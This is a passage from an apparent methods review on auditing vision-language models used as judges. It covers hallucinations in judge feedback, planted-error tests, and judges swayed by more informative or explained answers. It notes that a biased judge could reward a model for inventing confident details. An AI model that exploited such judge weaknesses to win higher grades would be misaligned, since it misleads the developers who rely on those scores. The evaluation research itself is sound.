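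These percentages resemble the affected-explanation rate, with some differences. An explanation with five false statements counts the same as one with a single false statement. The question also covers unsupported content, so some of the flagged statements may be true. Raters could use the caption as well as the image as support, so they might have accepted a false claim that an evaluator copied from the caption. The study may therefore have undercounted such repeated errors, which are a particular danger in a judge.

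The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol also comes from a demanding prompt, which required the model to list the claims in the caption, mark the evidence for each in the image and write one sentence per claim. A judge that writes a free paragraph about an answer might do worse. A judge with a low rate of unsupported content may still judge individual claims poorly. On AGITA-Bench, the students found the explanations from VisExMEM-9B and GPT-5.6 Sol almost equally good, but VisExMEM-9B's claim scores had a correlation of only 0.45 with people's ratings, compared with 0.65 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

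Neither Chen and colleagues nor Roy and colleagues sorted false statements into invented details, repeated errors and false denials, so their results can't show which kind is most common.

*MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark with a less direct measure. Models critique 4,471 answers to more than 500 kinds of multimodal task. GPT-4.1 scores each critique from 0 to 10 by comparing it with a reference critique, which is set at 8. GPT-4o wrote the reference critiques with access to the correct answers.

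Models that judge answers with similar accuracy can write critiques of very different quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL-72B judged the correctness of answers with 83.1% and 83.4% accuracy, but their critiques scored 8.1 and 6.9. These scores don't count false visual statements. A critique could lose points for being vague, or keep them despite describing an object that isn't in the image if GPT-4.1 failed to notice the error.

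Zeng and colleagues found that longer critiques tended to score higher, and they suspect that GPT-4.1 favours them. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL outscored the 72-billion version, 8.2 to 6.9, which they attribute to the smaller model's longer critiques. Longer critiques also have more room for false statements, so scores could rise along with the number of hallucinations. The ranking of five models stayed almost unchanged when a different model wrote the references or scored the critiques, but this test would not reveal a preference for length that all the scoring models shared.

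### False feedback in training data

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) publish an example of such errors in practice. To reduce hallucination in LLaVA-1.5, they used GPT-4V to find and correct errors in its answers. GPT-4V received the image, the question, LLaVA's answer and an approximate ideal answer. It scored each sentence from 1 to 4, named the type of error, gave a reason and rewrote the sentence if necessary.

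In the example, LLaVA-1.5 described a man playing a video game in a living room with a couch, a chair, a potted plant and a vase. GPT-4V's feedback was that the potted plant was "actually a vase with flowers" on a mantelpiece. It also changed the vase in the next sentence to a vase with flowers. Its description of the scene included a Christmas tree, a fireplace, framed pictures and several game controllers on the floor, "hinting at the presence of other players". Yang and colleagues note that this feedback contains hallucinations.

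The protocol would treat each of these as a separate statement. The statement about controllers on the floor can be checked against the image, while the one about other players is a hedged inference. The objection to the plant is especially important to check. If there were a plant in the room, the objection would be a false denial, and the correction would teach LLaVA-1.5 to remove a true detail, because GPT-4V's rewritten sentences went into the training data as preferred answers.

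The training still cut the share of the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model's answers that contained hallucinations from 34.7% to 11.6% on AMBER, a test of image descriptions. Imperfect feedback can evidently do more good than harm, at least when the training also includes ideal answers. The trained model also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects in the images, which Yang and colleagues attribute to a more conservative style. They don't report how often GPT-4V's feedback was false, so we can't tell how large the problem is from this example, only that it exists.

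### Using a second model to label the statements

Labelling 640 statements by hand is manageable, but repeating the work for every new judge or prompt soon becomes expensive. Another vision-language model could check the statements against the image instead. Research on detecting hallucinations in ordinary answers gives some idea of how well this might work.

SHROOM-Visions is a 2026 competition in which systems must mark exactly which characters in an answer's text the image does not support. Its dataset, from Mickus and colleagues, contains 20,000 answers in English, French, Italian and Chinese. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that combined five vision-language models, four of which the team had trained on human labels from the competition. The system marked a character when at least two models flagged it, and it came first in three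 of the four languages.

Even so, its average overlap with the human labels was 0.49. Overlap is the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. If each marked 20 characters and 13 of them were the same, the overlap would be 13/27, or 0.48. On a separate test set, the committee scored higher on misread text (0.40) and wrong counts (0.32) than on invented content (0.20), the category closest to a judge's invented details.

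These low scores are partly due to the human labels, which differ too much between annotators for any system to match. Ehsan and colleagues found that 80% to 86% of the characters marked as hallucinated, depending on the language, were marked by only one of the three annotators. Some annotators marked true background knowledge that was hard to verify, or accurate remarks that accompanied a false claim.

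Agreement among the models is informative. On average, 2.1 of the three annotators had marked a character that all five models flagged, compared with 0.1 for a character that none flagged. But there were so many unflagged characters that, by the published counts, they received about 45% of all the annotators' marks. An auditor could reasonably trust a unanimous flag more than a single one, but the absence of flags doesn't prove that a text is accurate.

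Single models used without such training look weaker. Mickus and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to name the type of hallucination, if any, in each answer, and counted its label as correct if any of the three annotators had chosen it. Under this generous rule, its accuracy was 46% to 57% on answers from five models. It raised many false alarms and missed many hallucinations. Gemma 3 is an old model, and GPT-5.6 Sol would probably do better, but GPT-5.6 Sol's correlation with human ratings of single claims is 0.65, so it could still be wrong often.

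All of these results come from captions and ordinary answers. Judges' explanations may be harder to check because they include claims that something is absent from the image. A model has to search the whole table to confirm that there is no knife on it, but can confirm that there is a knife as soon as it finds one. The checking model also reads the judge's description of the image, so it can repeat the judge's errors, just as the judge can repeat errors in the candidate answer. This risk is probably greatest when the checking model and the judge come from the same model family.

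Even a fairly accurate checking model can distort the rates. Suppose it flags 80% of false statements and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. In the invented audit, it would flag about 38 of the 48 false statements and about 30 of the 592 others. The statement error rate would appear to be 10.6% instead of 7.5%, and 44% of the flags would be wrong.

People therefore need to audit the checking model on statements from the judge's own explanations, including a random sample of those it passed as well as those it flagged. Reviewing only the flagged statements would reveal the 30 false alarms but none of the 10 misses. The sample of passed statements has to be large because only about 1.7% of them are false in this example, so 100 would contain one or two errors on average. The auditor should repeat the audit whenever the judge, its prompt or the kind of image changes.

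## Testing whether the judge catches planted errors

A planted-error test is designed to measure how often a judge gives a good grade to a wrong answer, which reading the judge's explanations doesn't show. The tester takes a correct answer, changes one visual detail, and sees whether the grade falls.

### How the test works

Suppose a candidate answer correctly describes a photograph as "A bowl of three green apples, with a knife to its left." The tester changes "green" to "red", gives the judge each version with the same photograph and question, and compares the grades. The versions differ only in the colour, so the altered one should get a lower grade.

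A language model can plant the errors. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to misdescribe something in the image, make the error hard for people to notice, and leave the final answer unchanged. Leaving the final answer unchanged matters when an answer contains reasoning, because a judge that looks only at the conclusion will miss the error. For example, if the question is how many pieces of fruit are on the table, an answer can wrongly describe them as three red apples and still correctly conclude "three".

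People then have to confirm that each change is an error. If the language model replaced "bowl" with "dish", the judge would be right not to flag it, but a tester who counted it as a planted error would record a miss.

Such harmless edits are still useful as controls, because a grade can fall for reasons unrelated to the error. Some judges penalise any rewording, and some grade the same answer differently from run to run. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), which plants faults in the records of medical AI agents, therefore measures both how often judges detect faults and how often they raise false alarms on correct records. It also counts misses separately for the most harmful faults, which would make sense for medical images too.

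For a judge that grades answers about images, the equivalent calculation is

discrimination = share of planted errors that lower the grade − share of harmless edits that lower the grade.

A judge that reacts to every edit scores zero, and so does a judge that reacts to none.

Planted errors can also help explain why a judge fails. Park and colleagues, for example, ask the judge directly about the altered detail. Khanbayov and Kurban reverse the procedure by editing the image and leaving the answer unchanged.

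### What counts as a miss

| Format | The judge misses the error if | Weakness of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | The altered answer's score is no lower than the correct answer's | A score can fall by chance |
| Pairwise comparison | It does not prefer the correct answer in both orders | Seeing the two versions together reveals where they differ |
| Score with a reference answer | It gives the altered answer a perfect score | A judge that rarely gives perfect scores appears to catch everything |

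These measures have different baselines. A judge that picked one of two answers at random would prefer the correct one in both orders a quarter of the time, so it would miss 75% of errors. A judge that gave random whole scores from 1 to 5 would miss 60%. A lower miss rate in one format therefore does not by itself show that the format is better.

### The FOCUS benchmark

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports a large-scale version of this test. Its benchmark, FOCUS, has 4,089 altered outputs, made up of 1,726 answers about images and 2,363 generated images. It covers 40 kinds of change, one of which, by the published counts, is the harmless edit.

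For the answers about images, the researchers chose 600 questions from seven existing benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote correct answers, people reviewed them, and Gemini then planted errors in them, following instructions for each kind of error. Human annotators compared every altered answer with its original in a tool that highlighted the changed words. They kept 1,253 altered answers with real errors that should lower the grade and 473 with harmless edits.

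These four kinds of error are the most relevant to visual hallucination:

| Kind of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 105 | Strawberries on a tablecloth become raspberries |
| Wrong attribute | 91 | A cupcake's rainbow sprinkles become chocolate sprinkles |
| Wrong spatial relation | 90 | A cardboard tiger that sticks out into a shop aisle is set back into the shelf |
| Invented detail in the answer | 83 | A lamppost gains a "Walk" signal and a pedestrian gains a red shopping bag |

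The rest include wrong numbers, misread charts, reversed causes and stories that conflict with the picture. Some items, like the lamppost example, contain more than one false detail, which should make them easier to catch.

Another 131 items contain no false claim. They replace a specific term with a vaguer one, such as "feline" for "orange tabby cat", or leave something out. A judge that doesn't lower the grade for these items hasn't missed an error in the sense used here, so the published rates are a less precise measure of missed errors. With a plain prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro left 32.3% of scores unchanged after a planted error. Without the 131 items, the figure could be from 24% to 36%, depending on how many of their scores it left unchanged.

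### Results by format and prompt

Four judges graded the answers: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. Khan and colleagues tried a plain prompt, one with a rubric or a set of rules, one that asked for separate verdicts on qualities ("axes") such as trustworthiness and visual grounding, and a combination.

The first number in each cell below is the percentage of real errors that did not affect the verdict, which should be low. The second is the percentage of harmless edits that did not affect it, which should be high.

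| Format and prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, plain | 41.6 / 43.1 | 32.3 / 43.4 | 44.1 / 47.8 | 40.6 / 50.0 |
| Single score, rubric | 47.6 / 48.0 | 36.6 / 42.0 | 44.8 / 46.3 | 40.8 / 45.7 |
| Single score, axes | 24.6 / 26.3 | 27.8 / 36.0 | 28.2 / 28.4 | 33.3 / 42.5 |
| Single score, axes and rubric | 24.6 / 27.2 | 27.9 / 36.5 | 26.4 / 25.8 | 37.6 / 46.1 |
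| Pairwise, plain | 22.8 / 12.8 | 13.1 / 14.6 | 15.7 / 18.3 | 14.3 / 14.0 |
| Pairwise, rules | 20.5 / 21.0 | 13.3 / 16.0 | 15.3 / 17.9 | 13.6 / 14.6 |
| Pairwise, axes | 14.5 / 12.3 | 11.6 / 12.7 | 15.7 / 22.2 | 13.7 / 13.7 |
| Pairwise, axes and rules | 16.3 / 14.9 | 11.9 / 12.0 | 17.2 / 22.5 | 14.7 / 14.9 |
| Reference answer | 19.9 / 22.7 | 15.1 / 17.3 | 18.7 / 24.0 | 21.8 / 26.1 |

Pairwise comparison is clearly the best format if only real errors are considered. The judges missed 12% to 23% of errors when they compared two answers, and 25% to 48% when they scored one answer at a time. Khan and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparison with axes is the most reliable set-up. They also found that axes improved single-answer scoring, while a general rubric often made it worse.

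The harmless edits make these results much less convincing. With a plain prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its score after 67.7% of real errors, but also after 56.6% of harmless edits. That gap of 11.1 points is the largest in the table. With axes and a rubric, GPT-5.4 changed its score slightly more often after harmless edits than after real errors. By a rough calculation, sampling error alone could produce most of the 36 gaps.

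Part of the problem with single scores is how missed errors are counted. Khan and colleagues count an error as missed only when the score stays the same, so by that wording a higher score also counts as a detection. A judge that picked scores from 1 to 5 at random would repeat its score only 20% of the time, so it would beat all four judges on this measure. Park and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the judge fails unless it gives the altered answer a lower score.

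The measure also favours axes, because a judge that gives several scores has more chances to change one of them. If each score had a 20% chance of differing between two runs on the same answer, at least one of three would differ 49% of the time. When Claude Opus 4.6 switched from the plain prompt to axes, its miss rate fell by 17.0 points, but the share of harmless edits it ignored also fell, by 16.8 points. The axes seem to have made it more likely to change its scores after any edit, without making it better at recognising errors.

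In pairwise comparison, the judges usually preferred one answer even when the edit was harmless, although the prompt let them call the answers equally good. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred one in about 85% of these pairs. Khan and colleagues don't say outright how often the judges preferred the original. If they usually did, something other than the planted error, such as smoother wording, may explain part of their success.

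A more generous explanation is that some of the harmless edits may have made the answer slightly worse. These edits were attempts to plant errors, but annotators decided they should not lower the grade. If an edit did make the answer slightly worse, it would be reasonable for the judge to prefer the original, though not to lower the edited answer's score. The paper gives no figure for agreement between annotators, so it is hard to tell how many edits were borderline.

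The reference-answer results have a similar weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a perfect score to 15.1% of answers with real errors and only 17.3% of those with harmless edits, so it seldom gave either kind a perfect score. The test was also easier than normal use because the reference was the original answer, which differed from the altered one only by the edit. When Khan and colleagues used a newly generated reference with different wording, Gemini's miss rate rose to 18.8%.

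FOCUS therefore supports using pairwise comparison when a developer expects one of two answers to contain a visual error. It doesn't support treating every preference as a sign that the judge found an error. For filtering training data, which means accepting or rejecting single answers, none of the four judges separated real errors from harmless edits well.

### Results by type of error

Khan and colleagues chart the results by category, averaged over judges and prompts. When the judges scored single answers, they had the most trouble with visual grounding, which covers the four kinds of error described above, and with semantic interpretation, such as calling a kimono a sari. They missed far fewer errors in both categories when comparing pairs of answers. The chart doesn't separate invented objects from wrong attributes or spatial relations.

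Invented objects may need particular care when the judge compares two answers, because adding a shopping bag, for example, makes an answer both false and more detailed. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues report in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* that judges often favour the more informative answer even when they can recognise that it conflicts with the image.

The judges did worse on generated images, where they had to check a picture against the prompt that produced it. With plain single scoring, they missed 46% to 55% of planted errors. Violations of physics and common sense, such as a shadow that points towards the light, were the hardest to catch.

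### More reasoning and unpenalised errors

All these results come from each model's highest reasoning setting. Khan and colleagues repeated the best single-score and pairwise prompts at low, medium and high settings. More reasoning helped when the judges scored single answers about images, but it generally made pairwise comparison worse. The researchers couldn't examine the models' reasoning, so they have no firm explanation. Developers should test a lower setting before paying for more reasoning, particularly for pairwise comparison.

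The judges also wrote a justification for each verdict. Khan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check whether the justifications from Gemini 3.1 Pro identified any mistake. Some mentioned a mistake even though the score stayed the same, as if a judge wrote that the apples were green and still accepted "three red apples". This mismatch was more common when answers were scored one at a time than in pairs.

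Counting these cases as detections improved the results only slightly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's justifications therefore didn't mention most of the errors it missed, and a stricter grading rule would not have caught them. Even this improvement may be overstated, because Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for any mistake, not just the planted one. The check covered only one judge, so the other three may behave differently.

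### Locating the error

A judge can lower a grade for the wrong reason, but it is less likely to point to the planted error by accident. *ViCrit* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this harder task of locating the error. ViCrit-Bench contains 607 images, each with a detailed caption in which one phrase is false. The captions come from a collection with an average caption length of 196 words. A model has to return the false phrase, and only an exact match counts as correct.

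People were more involved in making ViCrit-Bench than in making FOCUS. OpenAI's o3 corrected mistakes in the original captions, and human annotators then checked each caption, because a leftover mistake would give the model two errors to find when only the planted one counts. Annotators planted the errors by hand, and two others checked the results.

The table shows the percentage of errors that three of the strongest models located.

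| Planted error | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 67.5 | 68.8 | 57.5 |
| Material | 60.4 | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| Shape | 62.5 | 50.0 | 46.3 |
| Text in the image | 54.4 | 39.2 | 54.4 |
| Count | 50.0 | 43.8 | 26.3 |
| Colour | 46.3 | 50.0 | 36.3 |
| Condition, such as an action or expression | 22.8 | 30.4 | 38.0 |
| Spatial relation | 22.2 | 21.0 | 28.4 |
| All | 47.7 | 45.2 | 42.4 |

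Spatial relations were very hard for every model, and the best result Wang and colleagues report is 28.4%. They point out that the object errors mostly concern things in the foreground, so 68% may overstate how well models notice a wrong object elsewhere. Most rows are based on about 80 captions, so the margin of error is roughly 10 points either way. The three models' overall scores are also too close to rank them with confidence.

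These models date from 2025, so their scores are of limited use for choosing a judge now. The exact-match rule is strict, since a model gets no credit for explaining the error correctly in other words. But every caption contains an error, so a model never has to decide whether there is one, and ViCrit-Bench doesn't measure how often models report errors in correct captions. o3 may also have benefited from being used to clean the captions, because it was unlikely to be distracted by mistakes it had already overlooked.

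Wang and colleagues found that models with higher scores on general vision-language tests also located more errors, with a correlation of 0.96 across ten open models. But Khan and colleagues warn that general leaderboards don't reliably predict how well a model judges. Both can be true, because locating an error mainly tests how well a model reads the image, while judging also requires turning that reading into a grade.

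More recent tests suggest that locating errors is still difficult. *HalDec-Bench* (2026) includes captions written by several captioning models, so their errors are natural rather than planted. The largest Llama 4 did best of four models on the localisation task, and the text it marked overlapped the false passages by 18% to 26%, depending on which model wrote the captions. In *GAVEL* (2026), models have to draw a box around the relevant part of the image. GPT-5 was best at finding the approximate area and Qwen3-VL-30B at placing the box precisely, but the task was hard for both.

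### From planted errors to natural ones

A judge that catches planted errors may still miss the mistakes that models make on their own. *Mycelium* (2026), which compares methods of detecting hallucination, notes that results on synthetic errors don't necessarily carry over to natural ones.

Planted errors can be easier to catch than natural ones because the edit may clash with the text around it. In one FOCUS example, a story about a car hitting a snowman on a driveway calls the snowman a "yuki-daruma" and its scarf a "tenugui". A judge could flag these Japanese terms as out of place without looking at the picture. Natural errors are likely to fit the surrounding text better, because the model wrote the whole answer from the same reading of the image. A judge with similar training may also misread the image in the same way.

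Planted errors can also be harder to catch than the errors models make on their own, which are sometimes obvious, because testers often ask for changes that people would barely notice. Whether planted errors are easier or harder overall will depend on the model being judged and the images.

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) compares planted and natural errors directly, though in a different field. It examines a system that answers questions by querying a database and withholds answers it rates as doubtful. The system withheld 70% to 90% of the planted errors that a language-model judge was supposed to catch, depending on the kind of error, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had actually produced. Even the planted-error figures were too favourable, because the system already withheld about a third to two fifths of the same answers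 before anyone changed them. The gap may differ in size for images, but the result is a good reason to report planted and natural errors side by side.

*Mycelium* also describes an intermediate method, in which researchers create conditions that make a model more likely to hallucinate. One benchmark withholds text that the model needs to answer the question. For images, a developer could give the judged model a blurred copy and the judge the sharp original. The judged model would then produce the errors itself, but people would have to find and label them.

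Another limitation of FOCUS is that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the correct answers, planted the errors and served as a judge. It had the lowest miss rate in pairwise comparison, which might reflect a preference for its own original wording. Having all three roles could also have put it at a disadvantage, because it tried to plant errors that a vision-language model would overlook. The study can't separate these effects. A safer design would use one model family to write the answers, another to plant the errors and a third to judge them, or would rotate the roles to test whether the ranking changes.

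A developer can run a small version of the test on the judge's normal work. Suppose the judge grades 200 correct answers four times each: twice as written, once with a harmless rewording and once with a planted error. Suppose also that the grade falls below the first one for 20 of the exact repeats (10%), 36 of the rewordings (18%) and 130 of the planted errors (65%). The judge's discrimination is then 47 percentage points, the difference between the rates for planted errors and rewordings. The 10% rate for exact repeats shows how often the grade falls through chance variation alone.

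Two hundred answers are enough to estimate the overall detection rate, but not the rate for each of many kinds of error. With eight kinds of error and 25 answers for each, a detection rate of 65% would be uncertain by about 19 points either way, compared with about 9 points for 100 answers of one kind. It is usually better to focus on the few kinds that matter most for the task, such as misread values for charts or wrong spatial relations for descriptions of rooms.

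## Finding out whether the judge misread the image or followed the answer's text

A planted-error test can show that a judge accepted "three red apples" for a bowl of green ones, but it doesn't show why. The judge may have misread the apples as red, or it may have been able to tell that they were green and still accepted the answer. Its explanation doesn't settle the question, because a judge that writes "The bowl holds three red apples" could be reporting its own misreading or copying the candidate answer.

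The two causes need different repairs, since a sharper image or a stronger vision model will mainly help a judge that misreads.

### Asking the judge the question directly

Park and colleagues separate the two causes by asking the judge about the image separately from having it grade answers. In the apple example, the judge answers "What colour are the apples?" from the photograph. It also grades the correct answer and the altered, false one. The judge makes an error if it scores the false answer at least as high as the correct one. The error counts as misreading the image if the judge's reply to the direct question was "red", and as following the answer's text if the reply was "green".

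The test used material from Chen and colleagues' 2024 benchmark. The false answer in each pair differed from the correct one only in its claims about the image.

| Judge | Correct | Errors after a wrong direct answer (misreading) | Errors after a right direct answer (following the text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Flex-Judge, a model trained specifically to judge, both followed the answer's text slightly more often than they misread the image. Taken at face value, the figures mean that reading every image correctly would have removed at most 46% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors and 40% of Flex-Judge's. Both types of error were less common in Perception-Judge, a version of Flex-Judge that Park and colleagues trained to penalise false visual details.

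A lucky guess on the direct question can make a misreading look like text-following. Suppose a judge that can't make out a detail still guesses the direct answer correctly with probability g, and that guessing correctly is independent of the grade it gives. The measured misreading rate is then the true rate multiplied by 1 − g, and the remaining misreadings are counted as text-following in the last column. If g were 25%, as with four equally likely options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's true rates would be 18.7% for misreading and 11.7% for following the text. If g were 50%, as with yes-or-no questions, they would be 28.0% and 2.4%. These guessing rates are invented to illustrate how heavily the split depends on how hard the direct answer is to guess.

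The last column can also include errors that the judge recognised but treated as minor, and scores that varied by chance, neither of which is quite the same as believing the answer over the image. The figures still show that these judges often failed to use information they could produce when asked. Both are small models, and larger judges may have a different mix of errors.

### When only the visual detail is false

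A second experiment by Park and colleagues suggests the same thing. They compared each correct answer with two flawed versions, one with a false visual detail but sound reasoning, and one with both a false visual detail and faulty reasoning.

Suppose three guests want an apple each and the question is whether there are enough. These answers would follow the same pattern:

- Correct: "There are three apples, so each guest can have one."
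- False detail only: "There are two apples, so one guest will go without."
- False detail and bad reasoning: "There are two apples, so each of the three guests can have one."

A judge can reject the last answer without looking at the photograph, because two apples are not enough for three guests. The middle answer makes sense on its own, so only the photograph can show that it is wrong.

The untrained judges picked the correct answer more than 80% of the time when the alternative had both flaws. When only the visual detail was false, their accuracy fell by more than 10%. Even a judge that uses the image well should lose some accuracy here, because an answer with one flaw is harder to reject than an answer with two. Testing a version with bad reasoning and accurate details would help to separate the effects. Still, the result supports the earlier caution that a judge can catch planted errors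 without using the image when they clash with the surrounding text.

### A benchmark that points to perception

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly different conclusion in *VL-RewardBench*. They tested 16 models as judges on 1,250 pairs of answers and concluded that the models were limited mainly by visual perception and less by reasoning.

Li and colleagues' annotators labelled the kind of error in 895 pairs. In 531, the error concerned whether an object was present, and in 184 it concerned recognition, which includes reading text and identifying positions or scenes. The rest involved attributes, counts and other errors. Li and colleagues treated a further 318 pairs, all from mathematics and exam questions, as reasoning. For each kind, they divided the number of wrong preferences by the number of pairs.

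They report error rates above 67% for existence and recognition, compared with an average of 41.8% for reasoning. GPT-4o mini chose the wrong answer in 67.9% of the existence pairs, and Qwen2-VL-7B did so in 80.9% of the recognition pairs. Larger models did better, but the improvement varied by task. The counting error rate was 18.2 percentage points lower for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL than for the 7-billion version, while reasoning error rates fell by an average of only 6.0 points as models grew.

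These results don't contradict those of Park and colleagues, who compared causes of failure on one kind of question rather than different kinds of question. The labels used by Li and colleagues describe what is wrong with the candidate answer, not why the judge missed it. The answer "three red apples" would count as an attribute error even if the judge could say that the apples were green. Li and colleagues' perception failures therefore include the cases that Park and colleagues describe as following the text.

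Li and colleagues' selection method also made the perception problems harder. They had four small models judge a large pool of general and hallucination-related pairs and kept only the pairs that all four misjudged. People then removed pairs that were badly labeled or ambiguous, which cut the selection from 3,785 to 932. The reasoning pairs did not go through the same filter. One of the four small models, Qwen2-VL-7B, was later tested on the final set, so its 80.9% error rate is partly due to the selection. On randomly chosen pairs with the same mix of tasks, Gemini models scored above 95%.

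A judge that couldn't make out the disputed detail and guessed would be wrong about half the time, so an error rate of 68% or 81% is hard to explain by poor perception alone. Something must have made these judges choose the false answers more often than chance. Selecting pairs that similar models had already got wrong would have that effect, and so would a preference for some feature that the false answers shared.

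The perception bottleneck also largely disappears among the strongest judges in the study. Gemini 1.5 Pro was wrong on 27.5% of the hallucination pairs and 35.8% of the reasoning pairs, and GPT-4o on 32.4% and 29.5%. All of these models are now old. The benchmark is good evidence that weaker judges in 2024 often accepted false visual claims, but to find out how many of those errors were misreadings, researchers would have to ask each judge directly about what the images show.

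### Judges that prefer the more informative answer

A judge can favour a false answer because it offers more information. Zou and colleagues define informativeness as how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. In one of their cases, the question is what a park is called. One answer is that the picture doesn't show the name. The other gives a name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench. People preferred the first answer because no name is visible, but the judge chose the second. When the researchers asked the same model directly for the park's name, it replied that the image didn't show it.

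To measure this preference, they had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative. GPT-4o received the question and the two answers without the image, and its instructions were to ignore correctness. The researchers then calculated

informativeness bias = accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer − accuracy when people preferred the less informative answer.

On the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of pairs when they preferred the more informative answer, but on only 26.3% when they preferred the other one. The difference gives it a bias of 59.0 points, where a judge that did equally well in both cases would score zero. Li and colleagues chose pairs that judges had got wrong, but Zou and colleagues did not choose these pairs that way, so the choice of pairs is much less likely to explain a result so far below 50%.

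Informative answers are usually longer, and a judge might prefer them only for their length. Zou and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on pairs of answers of nearly equal length.

| Judge | Informativeness bias, all pairs | Informativeness bias, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 52.9 | 40.2 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 60.2 | 36.7 |

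The bias shrank but remained large, so telling a judge to ignore length or trimming answers to the same length would leave much of it in place.

A judge with this bias can still achieve a respectable average, because the more informative answer is often the better one. People preferred it in about 68% of the pairs. If p is that share, GPT-4o's expected accuracy is

85.3p + 26.3(1 − p),

which gives 66% for the original mix and 56% if the pairs are evenly divided. Below a share of about 40%, GPT-4o would do worse than a coin toss. A developer who takes a judge's accuracy from a published benchmark therefore needs to know whether fuller answers are as likely to be right in the new task. They may well not be if the judged model tends to invent details.

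GPT-4o was both a judge and the model that decided which answers were informative, so its preferences could have influenced both results. This can't fully explain the bias, because LLaVA 1.6 has an equally large one. People may also have preferred some of the shorter answers because they were concise, with no visual error involved. Zou and colleagues report that judges often answered correctly when asked directly, but they give only examples, while Park and colleagues counted such cases.

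As in the park example, an honest answer that the picture doesn't contain the requested information is almost always less informative than a confident guess. A benchmark that relied on a judge biased toward informative answers could therefore rank the guessing model higher, and training on the judge's preferences could teach a model to invent details. To counter the bias, Zou and colleagues propose BIRCH, a method in which the judge corrects the candidate answers against the image before comparing them.

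### The same answer with and without an explanation

Two answers in a pair can differ in many ways besides informativeness. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem in their benchmark, JUPE, by keeping the image, question and candidate answer fixed and changing only the explanation that comes with the answer. This explanation is separate from anything the judge writes.

The main set contains the 96 wrong and 84 correct answers described earlier. GPT-5.4 mini wrote each answer together with a chain of thought, meaning the reasoning that led to it. In another version, it received the finished answer and wrote a plain justification. Both explanations were 80 to 100 words long. The prompt asked the judge to decide from the image whether the final answer was correct, so a convincing explanation shouldn't have made a wrong answer acceptable.

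There were also two controls: a generic paragraph about "key visual elements" that could fit any picture, and a chain of thought written for a different question in the same field. The table gives the average rates for the 14 judges.

| Text attached to the answer | CRR (wrong answers rejected) | IRR (correct answers rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
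| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Generic paragraph | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Explanation for another question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

When answers included a chain of thought, the judges rejected about a third fewer of the wrong ones and half as many of the correct ones. Deliberately persuasive explanations had about the same average effect as ordinary ones.

The generic paragraph slightly increased rejections, so extra text alone did not make the judges more lenient. They became more lenient only when the explanation supported the particular answer. When the explanation concerned a different question, they rejected more than half of the correct answers, even though the answers and images were the same. The judges had been instructed to assess the final answer, although irrelevant reasoning after an answer is an understandable reason to doubt it.

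Judges also reversed confident verdicts. Of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, they accepted 36% to 39% once a plausible explanation was attached. With the generic paragraph, they accepted 10%, which roughly indicates how many verdicts change for reasons other than an explanation's support for the answer.

The averages conceal large differences. CRR fell by about 20 points for the eight open models, and InternVL3.5-8B went from rejecting 41.7% of wrong answers to 12.5% when it saw a chain of thought. Four of the six proprietary judges lost between 4 and 13 points, and two became better at rejecting wrong answers:

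- Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 61.5% to 63.5% with a chain of thought and to 67.7% with a plain justification. It reacted in much the same way to the generic paragraph, which suggests that it paid little attention to the argument itself.
- GPT-5.6 Luna went from 28.1% to 34.4% and 38.5%, and it also rejected slightly fewer correct answers. The improvement didn't last on a separate set of questions about locating objects, where explanations made it more likely to accept wrong answers.

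The main set has only 96 wrong answers, so a rejection rate near 40% is uncertain by about 10 points either way, although comparing the same answers with and without explanations reduces the uncertainty. The judges also ran at each provider's lowest reasoning setting, and a judge that spends longer checking the image might be harder to sway.

Cai and colleagues also tested explanations by Gemini 3 Flash, which lowered CRR by 12.4 points, almost exactly as much as the plain justifications by GPT-5.4 mini. The effect also appeared when judges gave numerical scores or reasoned before the verdict. It was larger when the answer and explanation formed a single open-ended reply, which is how many models normally respond. It also appeared on questions that the judges could usually answer correctly themselves, much like the cases of text-following that Park and colleagues found.

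### Separating leniency from the ability to tell answers apart

Explanations lowered both CRR and IRR, so the judges caught fewer wrong answers and accepted more correct ones. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, helps show whether they had become less able to tell correct answers from wrong ones or more willing to accept any answer.

The theory assumes that the judge forms an impression of how wrong each answer seems and rejects the answer if the impression passes a cut-off. Impressions vary, so those of wrong answers form one bell curve and those of correct answers another. Two numbers describe the result:

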